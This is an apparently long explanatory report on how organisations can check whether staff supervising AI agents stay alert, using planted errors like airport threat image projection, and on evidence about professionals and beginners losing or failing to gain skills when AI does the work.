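A *planted error* is a mistake that an organisation inserts into work under review to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have used this method for years, in a technique called threat image projection. Security officers check X-ray images of passengers' bags, where real bombs and guns are extremely rare. Software adds a prerecorded image of a prohibited item to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of the bags.

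An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the image again without it, because the real bag could also contain a threat. If the item was not fictional, staff examine the bag. Officers also get a message when they miss a fictional item.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores are meaningful, using about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared each officer's results on one half of the images with those on the other half to estimate *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With about 100 images per officer, reliability reached 0.7, the usual minimum, as long as the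 images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth on average.

The scores also predicted how well officers did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure people's ability to find real ones. In an earlier study, officers considered about a third of the fictional images unrealistic, so planted errors may not need to be perfect imitations. Airports also hope that frequent fictional threats and feedback make officers more attentive, but Buser and colleagues did not test this.

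For the accounts clerk, the company could do the same in four steps:

1. The software takes a payment the agent has prepared, holds it back, and puts an altered copy in her queue. The copy might have two digits of the bank account swapped.
2. The copy has no connection to the payment system, so approving it pays nobody. After she decides, the software deletes the copy and returns the original to the queue for a real review. It also keeps a register of the copies so that someone can confirm none remain in the accounts.
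3. The software counts the error as caught only if she identifies the altered detail. It separately counts how often she rejects payments that were correct.
4. She learns the result immediately. If she missed the error, she sees the altered number beside the supplier's real one.

She should know in advance that the company plants errors, as the airport's officers did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing an error could lead to a break, a move to other work or more training. The method fits work that waits for approval, but is harder to use when an agent has already sent the email. The company could still plant errors in a copy of the log.

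### What 12 out of 20 means

Suppose the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. Her true rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is roughly 39% to 78%. A colleague who catches 15 of 20 errors has an interval of 53% to 89%, so the company can't confidently say who is better. If two people both catch 60% of errors in the long run, their scores out of 20 would differ by three or more about 40% of the time by chance. If the clerk had caught 60 of 100, her interval would be 50% to 69%.

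Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula describes how reliability changes with the number of planted items. If reliability is *r* for one set, then for a set *k* times as large it is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.7, a 20-item version would have a reliability of only 0.32, so about two thirds of the variation in people's scores would be noise. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the results have consequences for individuals. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 items and reaching 0.9 about 390, assuming that clerks differ from each other as much as airport officers do.

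A clerk who reviews 30 payments a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would see about one planted error a day. That comes to 20 in a month and 170 in about nine months. A company can use the first month's results to coach her and to estimate how well a whole team is doing, but not to decide her bonus.

### Override rates and review times

Planted errors take work to prepare, so companies may prefer to measure override rates and response times, as IMDA suggests, because their software can already collect them. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how these figures change. They consider it a warning sign if reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, if reviewers spend no longer on complex work than on simple work, or if reviewers disagree with the agent less and less. They would also check whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

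These trends can also have innocent explanations. The clerk may override the agent less because a new model makes fewer mistakes, and she may work faster because she has learned where to look. Planted errors help distinguish these explanations from inattention. If her overrides fall but she catches as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved. If she also catches fewer planted errors, she may have stopped reading carefully.

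Taking longer over a review does not necessarily make it better. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer to decide accepted wrong advice less often (a correlation of −0.41), but they also rejected correct advice more often (0.35). The slower students may have been more sceptical without being more accurate.

The figures become less useful once people have targets to meet, which is an example of Goodhart's law. If managers question short review times, the clerk can leave a payment open without reading it. If they want more overrides, she can reject a harmless payment every morning.

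Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Some airports already reward or penalise officers for their scores on fictional threats. A company that only wants to improve supervision could give managers team totals and show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer and a trainer. It should also tell staff what it records and delete individual timings after a short period. Managers could no longer identify weak reviewers themselves, but with such small samples they would probably pick the wrong people anyway.

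### Who gets the agent first, and when to retrain

A company can limit early damage by giving an agent first to staff who have completed the training and letting it do only a few things. They will probably find failures that the course should cover before the next group starts.

If the company cannot train every team at once, it can choose the order at random. The teams still waiting are then a comparison group, and both groups can take the same test on work with known errors. If the most enthusiastic teams go first, managers won't know whether a better result comes from the course or from enthusiasm.

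Making access depend on a test is reasonable, but many weak reviewers will pass a short one. Suppose reviewers must catch 14 of 20 errors to pass. Someone who catches 60% of errors on average has a 25% chance of passing, and a 58% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The company could use a longer test, or grant wider permissions gradually as results from planted errors accumulate.

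It is unclear how often people need refreshers. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils two days after the workshop, while the teams of Bahner, Puppart and Stringham each measured the effects in the same session as the training. None of these experiments shows whether the benefit lasts for a month.

Lessons about a model's weaknesses also go out of date. On one set of maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching about GPT-3.5 Turbo but only one about GPT-4o. A clerk who learned the old list would waste time on problems the new model had largely overcome, and might miss new ones. A company should therefore schedule refreshers when the model or its permissions change, in addition to any annual one. It can also offer them when results decline. The EU, for example, requires extra training for airport officers whose scores fall below a threshold.

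### Whether general training can replace knowledge of the task

Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who know the work itself, from oversight experts, who train to detect AI failures. Employers might want to hire a few oversight experts to supervise agents in every department. Some skills transfer between jobs, such as reading an action log or checking the outbox for an email the agent says it sent. Newcomers may benefit most from learning these basics, since in Stringham and colleagues' study, people without a graduate-level background in computer science improved more than those with one.

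But people who are suspicious of advice still need to know the task to do it correctly. Puppart and Aru's students rejected wrong advice 69 times but then solved the puzzle themselves only 22 times (32%), not much better than guessing among the four possible answers. A lack of task knowledge may also explain why an earlier experiment, which used the same descriptions of a model's weaknesses as Stringham and colleagues, found no improvement in the accuracy of people's answers.

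People who know the task supervise AI somewhat better, but not reliably. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 76%. When it also gave its reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, better programmers fixed more silent defects, but experience of delegating work to agents made no detectable difference.

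A company could reply that an oversight expert only needs to notice a problem and pass it to someone who can solve it. This works for errors that are visible without specialist knowledge, such as a payment to an account that is not in the supplier records. But if the agent pays the right supplier the right amount and records a new machine as an office expense, an oversight expert may see nothing wrong and never pass the entry on. An accountant would probably notice the error, as long as she still does enough bookkeeping herself to remember the rules.

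## Whether experienced professionals lose skills when they use AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had for more than a decade used a non-AI automated system that applied accounting rules for them. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The evidence on AI covers shorter periods, because few people have used AI agents for even two years, and most of that evidence comes from studies of a single medical procedure.

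### How skills fade without use

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months without using the skill, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may work at nearly the old pace while making many more mistakes, and a manager who measures only output might not notice. These are averages for people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. A professional with twenty years of practice would probably lose the skill more slowly.

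Skill loss also depends on the type of task. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results and found that people lost skill at mental tasks faster than at physical ones. After more than a year without practice, average performance was 1.4 standard deviations below its level at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would do worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found the greatest loss in tasks that required moderate thought and almost no physical effort, as much office work does.

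A likely reason is that physical tasks give more cues about what to do next. A pilot who sees the aircraft's nose drop pulls back without having to remember a rule, and sees at once whether it worked. A procedure such as closing the month's accounts gives fewer cues, because finishing one step does not always show what the next one is. Diagnosis is even harder to keep up, because it depends on remembering what many different problems look like, including rare ones, and on continuing to search when everything seems normal. An agent that prepares payments leaves its user the clicking but takes over the procedure and much of the diagnosis, which she is more likely to forget.

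People can also do worse without losing any skill. Someone used to a machine that catches what they miss may look less carefully when it is off. Their attention might recover within days, whereas someone who has lost a skill has to relearn it. A drop in performance alone does not show which has happened.

### The colonoscopy study in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

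Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

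The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The rate fell at all four centres, and the overall drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The centres also became busier after the AI arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

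The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment accounts for both differences but not for others that nobody recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The study also had no comparison centre that carried on without AI, so it cannot rule out a seasonal change.

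Part of the fall may also be *regression to the mean*, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. It is hard to see why AI would affect women's skills five times as much as men's, so it seems more likely that the women's rate was unusually high that autumn.

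Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that if doctors had lost skill, they should have found fewer advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer. That number hardly changed. The objection is weaker than it seems, because advanced adenomas are often large, and a doctor who looks less carefully would probably miss small adenomas first.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, disuse is a poor explanation for it. The doctors did almost as many colonoscopies without AI in the second period as in the first, because the total had risen so much. Specialists with decades of experience would be unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months while still practising regularly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved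 less during colonoscopy when they had AI support. If that is what happened, the Polish doctors had changed their habits but had not yet forgotten how to find adenomas.

In a later exchange of letters in the same journal, three of the researchers said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, designed their study from the start to test for lasting effects. Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies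 in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is easier to collect than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory results, but it is less well validated.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after using the AI. Among the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

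This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of two or three, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it. If they mostly ignored it, they were unlikely to become dependent on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the months of ordinary practice they had gained since the first could have hidden a loss.

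The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors used it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that working with AI may reduce performance temporarily, and that the effect disappears once doctors stop using it. This fits a change in attention rather than a loss of skill.

A third study fits that explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The doctors used AI throughout, as in Poland, but their detection rate in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who started with a rate of at least 25% improved even without AI, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term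 learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could offset some loss of skill.

One of the three studies found a decline, and that study also had the most obvious alternative explanations for its result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of doctors losing skill apart from the Polish study. A better test, which none of the three studies ran, would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without AI.

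### Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

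Airline pilots, however, keep flying, but they watch a computer do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined whether this was enough to maintain their skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Another airline pilot played the copilot, carrying out instructions but giving no advice.

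The researchers tested control of the aircraft by counting how often pilots strayed from their course, missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots or missed an altitude by more than 300 feet. Pilots missed 13 of 144 assignments when they approached the airport area entirely by hand and 5 of 144 with full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these systems off, so the skill had lasted well with little use.

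Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, pilots had to follow a paper chart, work out where they were and set up the radio equipment for each stage. All of them had trained in this, and none still practised it. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but many lost track of the procedure:

- Four did not set the final course to the runway.
- Seven misjudged, by two nautical miles or more, the point at which they had to give up the landing if they could not see the runway.
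- Three flew below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.
- Six then flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

Only one pilot finished without any mistake of this kind.

The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the system that normally warns of such failures. Pilots found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to work out what it was. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something odd, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, blocked sensors made every speed reading wrong. All but one pilot slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

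An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow what the automation does may keep their mental skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. That is plausible, but people who are easily distracted might also do worse in a simulator regardless of their habits at work.

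A more basic weakness of the study is that nobody tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so some may never have been good at diagnosing failed instruments. Still, pilots who had trained on this navigation equipment are unlikely to have always made so many errors with it, and the pattern matches the 1971 experiment. The findings suggest that people who use agents may lose the ability to plan the work or find out why it went wrong, even if they can still operate the software by hand.

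### Software engineers

Programmers use agents more heavily than almost any other profession, yet good evidence about their skills is scarce. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. The paper introduces the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. The survey asked about engineers' perceptions and did not test their programming, so it shows that they now have a different kind of work to do, but not whether they can still do the old kind.

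A trial by Anthropic measured what 52 participants learned from a new exercise, and most of them were junior, as the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes. Lenharo's article presents the trial as evidence that engineers are losing skills, but the trial did not test whether experts forget what they already know. Margondai and colleagues conclude that the evidence for deskilling in software engineering still consists of data from companies' coding tools and engineers' reports about themselves.

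AI researchers have paid little attention to whether experienced professionals lose skills when they use AI. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on deskilling, although the 2025 conferences alone published about 18,000 papers. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and psychologists and medical researchers publish elsewhere. Even so, existing studies can't show whether experienced engineers are losing a good deal of skill or almost none.

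### What professionals worry about

Many professionals worry that AI will erode skills, but fewer worry about their own. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 88% of physicians had at least some concern about skill loss from relying on AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. Seventy per cent were concerned about current medical students and junior doctors, but only 28% were concerned about themselves, compared with 35% of early-career doctors.

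Lenharo reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worry about losing their skills, which seems to contradict this. But the figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, where they refer to concern about "deskilling" in general. The survey found that 68% of patients were also concerned, so the question almost certainly wasn't only about respondents' own skills. Wolters Kluwer also sells software to hospitals.

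None of these percentages measures how much skill anyone has lost. Doctors may be right that younger colleagues face the greater risk, or they may find it easier to imagine the problem in other people. Most of them also don't use AI the way the endoscopists did. O'Reilly (2026) writes in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* that the Association found 81% of physicians use AI at work, most often to summarise research and standards of care. A survey about AI in general is therefore weak evidence about whether, for example, radiologists are getting worse at reading scans.

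### Whether a person with AI does better overall

Losing a skill may not matter if people get better results with AI than they did alone. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend less effort watching every frame and more on reaching the hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

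There is good evidence that AI can improve results. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% and reduced missed adenomas by 55%. The AI mostly helped doctors find very small growths, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI prevents cancer.

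Whether the gain outweighs a loss of skill depends on how often people must work without AI. Let *a* be the detection rate with AI, *b* the rate without it after doctors have become used to it, and *b*₀ their original rate. If they work without AI in a share *u* of cases, their average is (1 − u)a + ub. This is better than the original rate as long as

u < (a − b₀) / (a − b)

Suppose the Polish fall was real, so that *b*₀ is 28.4% and *b* is 22.4%. If AI raises the original rate by 20%, *a* is 34.1%, and doctors do better on average than before as long as they have AI in just over half of their cases. If the 20% applies to the reduced rate *b* instead, *a* is only 26.9%, and doctors do worse than before even if the AI is always on.

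Budzyń and colleagues think the second possibility deserves attention. The trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it. If earlier use of AI had made the doctors without it less careful, the trials would exaggerate its benefit. At the Polish centres, the rate with AI was 25.3%, above the 22.4% without it but below the 28.4% before AI was introduced. However, if different patients or busier clinics caused the fall, they would have lowered the rate with AI too. In that case, AI helped and nobody lost any skill. The figures fit either explanation, so hospitals should compare results with AI both to results from before they introduced it and to results on days without it.

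Outside medicine, AI does not always improve results either. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an agent did not help professional developers finish more tasks, work faster or produce solutions that functioned better. The developers had little experience with agents, and by the second day the quality of their code had improved relative to work without AI, so they might benefit later. Margondai and colleagues add that in many experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Most of those experiments used older, simpler systems, but the problem may continue with better ones if people cannot tell when the AI is right and when they are right themselves.

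### When performance without AI matters

Losing skills matters most obviously during outages, which is why IMDA treats lost tradecraft as a business continuity risk. An accounts department can often wait a day for its agent to come back, unlike a pilot whose instruments have failed, but it can hardly wait a month. The accountants in the 2018 study presumably found out what they had forgotten only when they needed it.

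Harm in unusual cases is harder to notice, because the AI keeps working. In the 28 colonoscopy trials, AI did not significantly change the detection of sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also become cancerous but look different from ordinary adenomas. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's marks may stop searching systematically and miss what it does not mark. The average detection rate could rise while patients with unusual growths did worse, and the calculation above would not show this because it counts every case equally.

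Users need skill every day to judge the AI's work, even if the AI never breaks down. Agents also differ most from the colonoscopy system in how their work is judged. The colonoscopy system marks a spot, and the doctor looks at it and decides. An agent delivers a completed payment or a page of code, and the user has to work out what a good one would look like. A programmer who loses skill will probably miss more silent defects, as less skilled programmers did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

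Professionals do not need to keep every skill they once had. An accountant who can no longer add long columns by hand has lost very little, because spreadsheets add correctly and she can check a total in other ways. But she still needs to know the accounting rules her agent applies to tell when it gets them wrong.

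## Whether beginners still acquire skills when agents do the work

The accountants, doctors and pilots in these studies already had skills they could lose, but a trainee who joins an accounts department after it has started using an agent has yet to develop such skills. Without the agent, she might have spent her first year matching invoices to orders, and learned what an ordinary invoice looks like, which suppliers send the same one twice, and why a total can be wrong. An agent can do the matching without teaching her any of this. Because the work still gets done, she and her manager may not notice that she isn't learning the job.

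Beginners who leave the work to agents may never acquire the skill themselves, which is called *never-skilling*. A related problem can be even harder to see. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use the term *mis-skilling* for acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. They also describe a junior doctor who struggled to explain the reasoning behind a flawless AI-written note. A supervisor who read only the note would have thought the doctor was doing well.

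*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people develop an ability by attempting something, failing and revising. If a tool does the attempting and revising for a learner, the ability may never form. This is a theory, but researchers can test its main prediction by letting some beginners practise with AI, taking it away, and comparing them with beginners who practised without it.

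### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the Anthropic trial mentioned in the previous section. In the trial, 52 programmers worked on two short tasks using Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

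The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

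The quiz tested concepts, reading code and debugging, which people need to check an agent's work. It did not ask them to write code, since AI can easily correct their syntax. The gap was largest in debugging, probably because people without AI got more practice at it. They hit a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Some of these errors, such as forgetting to wait for an operation to finish, forced people to understand how the library worked.

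The participants were new to Trio, but few were new to programming. Anthropic describes most of them as junior, yet 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced professionals, like trainees, may learn less about a new tool when they use AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

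| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

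The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Understanding the code seems to have mattered more than the effort of typing it, since people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

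### Practising with answers on request

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tools in maths classes at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, and each had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. One group practised with only their textbook and notes. A second also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a GPT-4 tutor designed to guide them through a problem instead of just giving the solution.

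The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that an ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48% and a guided tutor raised them by 127%. All the pupils then took an exam without AI, and those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The 17% is relative, so if pupils without AI had averaged 60 marks, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

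Pupils with the guided tutor did about as well in the exam as those without AI. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that this group had no statistically significant gain. The tutor prevented the harm but taught pupils no more than their textbooks did, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. A teacher who judged the three groups by their practice work would have badly misjudged what they had learned.

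Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for similar effects in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. About half could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar that already contained the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People could skip problems, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

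| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after practising with AI | Solved after practising without AI | Skipped, with and without AI practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could meet this requirement by copying. As a result, they excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before practising, which made the comparison fairer. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

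The evidence that people became worse at solving problems alone is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Differences in ability or motivation could explain some of this gap. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Because the AI is very unlikely to have improved the skills of people who didn't use it, they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, though the short test beforehand had not revealed this.

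Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to get around this problem by penalizing some people less than others for using help. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. During a 20-minute middle phase, two groups could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, for a small or larger deduction in points. A third group had no button. The simulated helper was always right.

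All three groups improved, but people with cheap help seemed to improve least. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.95 for those without help. The evidence for this difference is weak (a one-sided *p* below 0.10), and by the end all three groups were equally accurate. People who previously had cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had none. Of the 82 people who had a help button, 33 never pressed it, which would have made any effect of the help harder to detect.

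The time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. Participants chose when to ask, so this could again reflect differences between people. But it suggests that someone who tries first and then asks for help may still learn.

### Consultants who did data science

In the largest workplace experiment, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants to two groups in spring 2024, and 487 of them finished. Most had little or no coding experience. One group received ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and brief training in using it for technical problems. The other learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person then worked on two data science tasks, chosen at random from three, with 90 minutes for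 each.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than consultants without it, 20 points higher on statistics and about 17 points higher on prediction. Their coding scores came close to the average of 44 BCG data scientists who did the same tasks without AI. But when both groups of consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better.

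The consultants did no worse either, unlike the programmers and pupils. ChatGPT helped them produce far better work but taught them no more than a web search did. People may not learn much data science in three hours by any method. The more recent version of the paper, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, more cautiously reports no evidence of lasting knowledge.

The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also less accurate than those who had not at predicting which problems it would solve, and they overestimated its abilities. Practice with a tool therefore does not always teach people when to check it, which is a concern for supervision.

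Managers can make a similar mistake about their staff. Neely (2026) writes in *The skill was in the tool, not the person* that most organisations he works with treat good AI-assisted work as a sign that a junior employee is developing. In the puzzle experiment, people also did worse alone than their results with help would have predicted. A manager who promotes the trainee because her invoices are always right may be rewarding her for the agent's accuracy.

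### Beginners who learned with AI

Other studies found that AI did not stop beginners from learning. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They randomly assigned the apprentices to work either with ChatGPT or, as in a vocational exam, without internet access. Everyone did one task from their curriculum and two that went beyond it.

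The apprentices with ChatGPT scored 26 to 44 percentage points higher than the others, roughly double their scores. After each task, they answered four questions about the material without AI and showed that they understood it at least as well as the other apprentices, and better on several tasks. ChatGPT also made apprentices more likely to attempt the tasks people found hardest. Someone who leaves a page blank gets little practice, so help with getting started may be worth more to a beginner than the practice it replaces.

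Workers can also keep some of the benefits of AI help when it is unavailable. The study of customer support staff that IMDA cites covered 5,172 people, whose AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. Tsipursky reports that staff who had worked with the assistant kept some of their productivity gains during outages. Less experienced staff had also begun to communicate more like the best performers. This evidence is suggestive, because the outages were not part of a designed experiment and the study covered only one firm.

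Law students seem to have benefited too. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports on a University of Minnesota study in which upper-level students used AI early in a project and then had to continue without it. These students did better in the later work. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* attributes this to AI having helped them understand the legal rules. AI was less useful for revising finished work, where it sometimes made stronger writers do worse. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

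In an experiment that lasted longer than most of the others, David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI tool for three months, according to the newsletter The Signal. Raters who did not know who had used AI judged the quality of the lawyers' drafting, as the researchers had planned in the AEA RCT Registry. Junior lawyers improved most while they had the tool. When everyone later worked without it, the lawyers who had used it still did 0.32 standard deviations better on average than those who had not.

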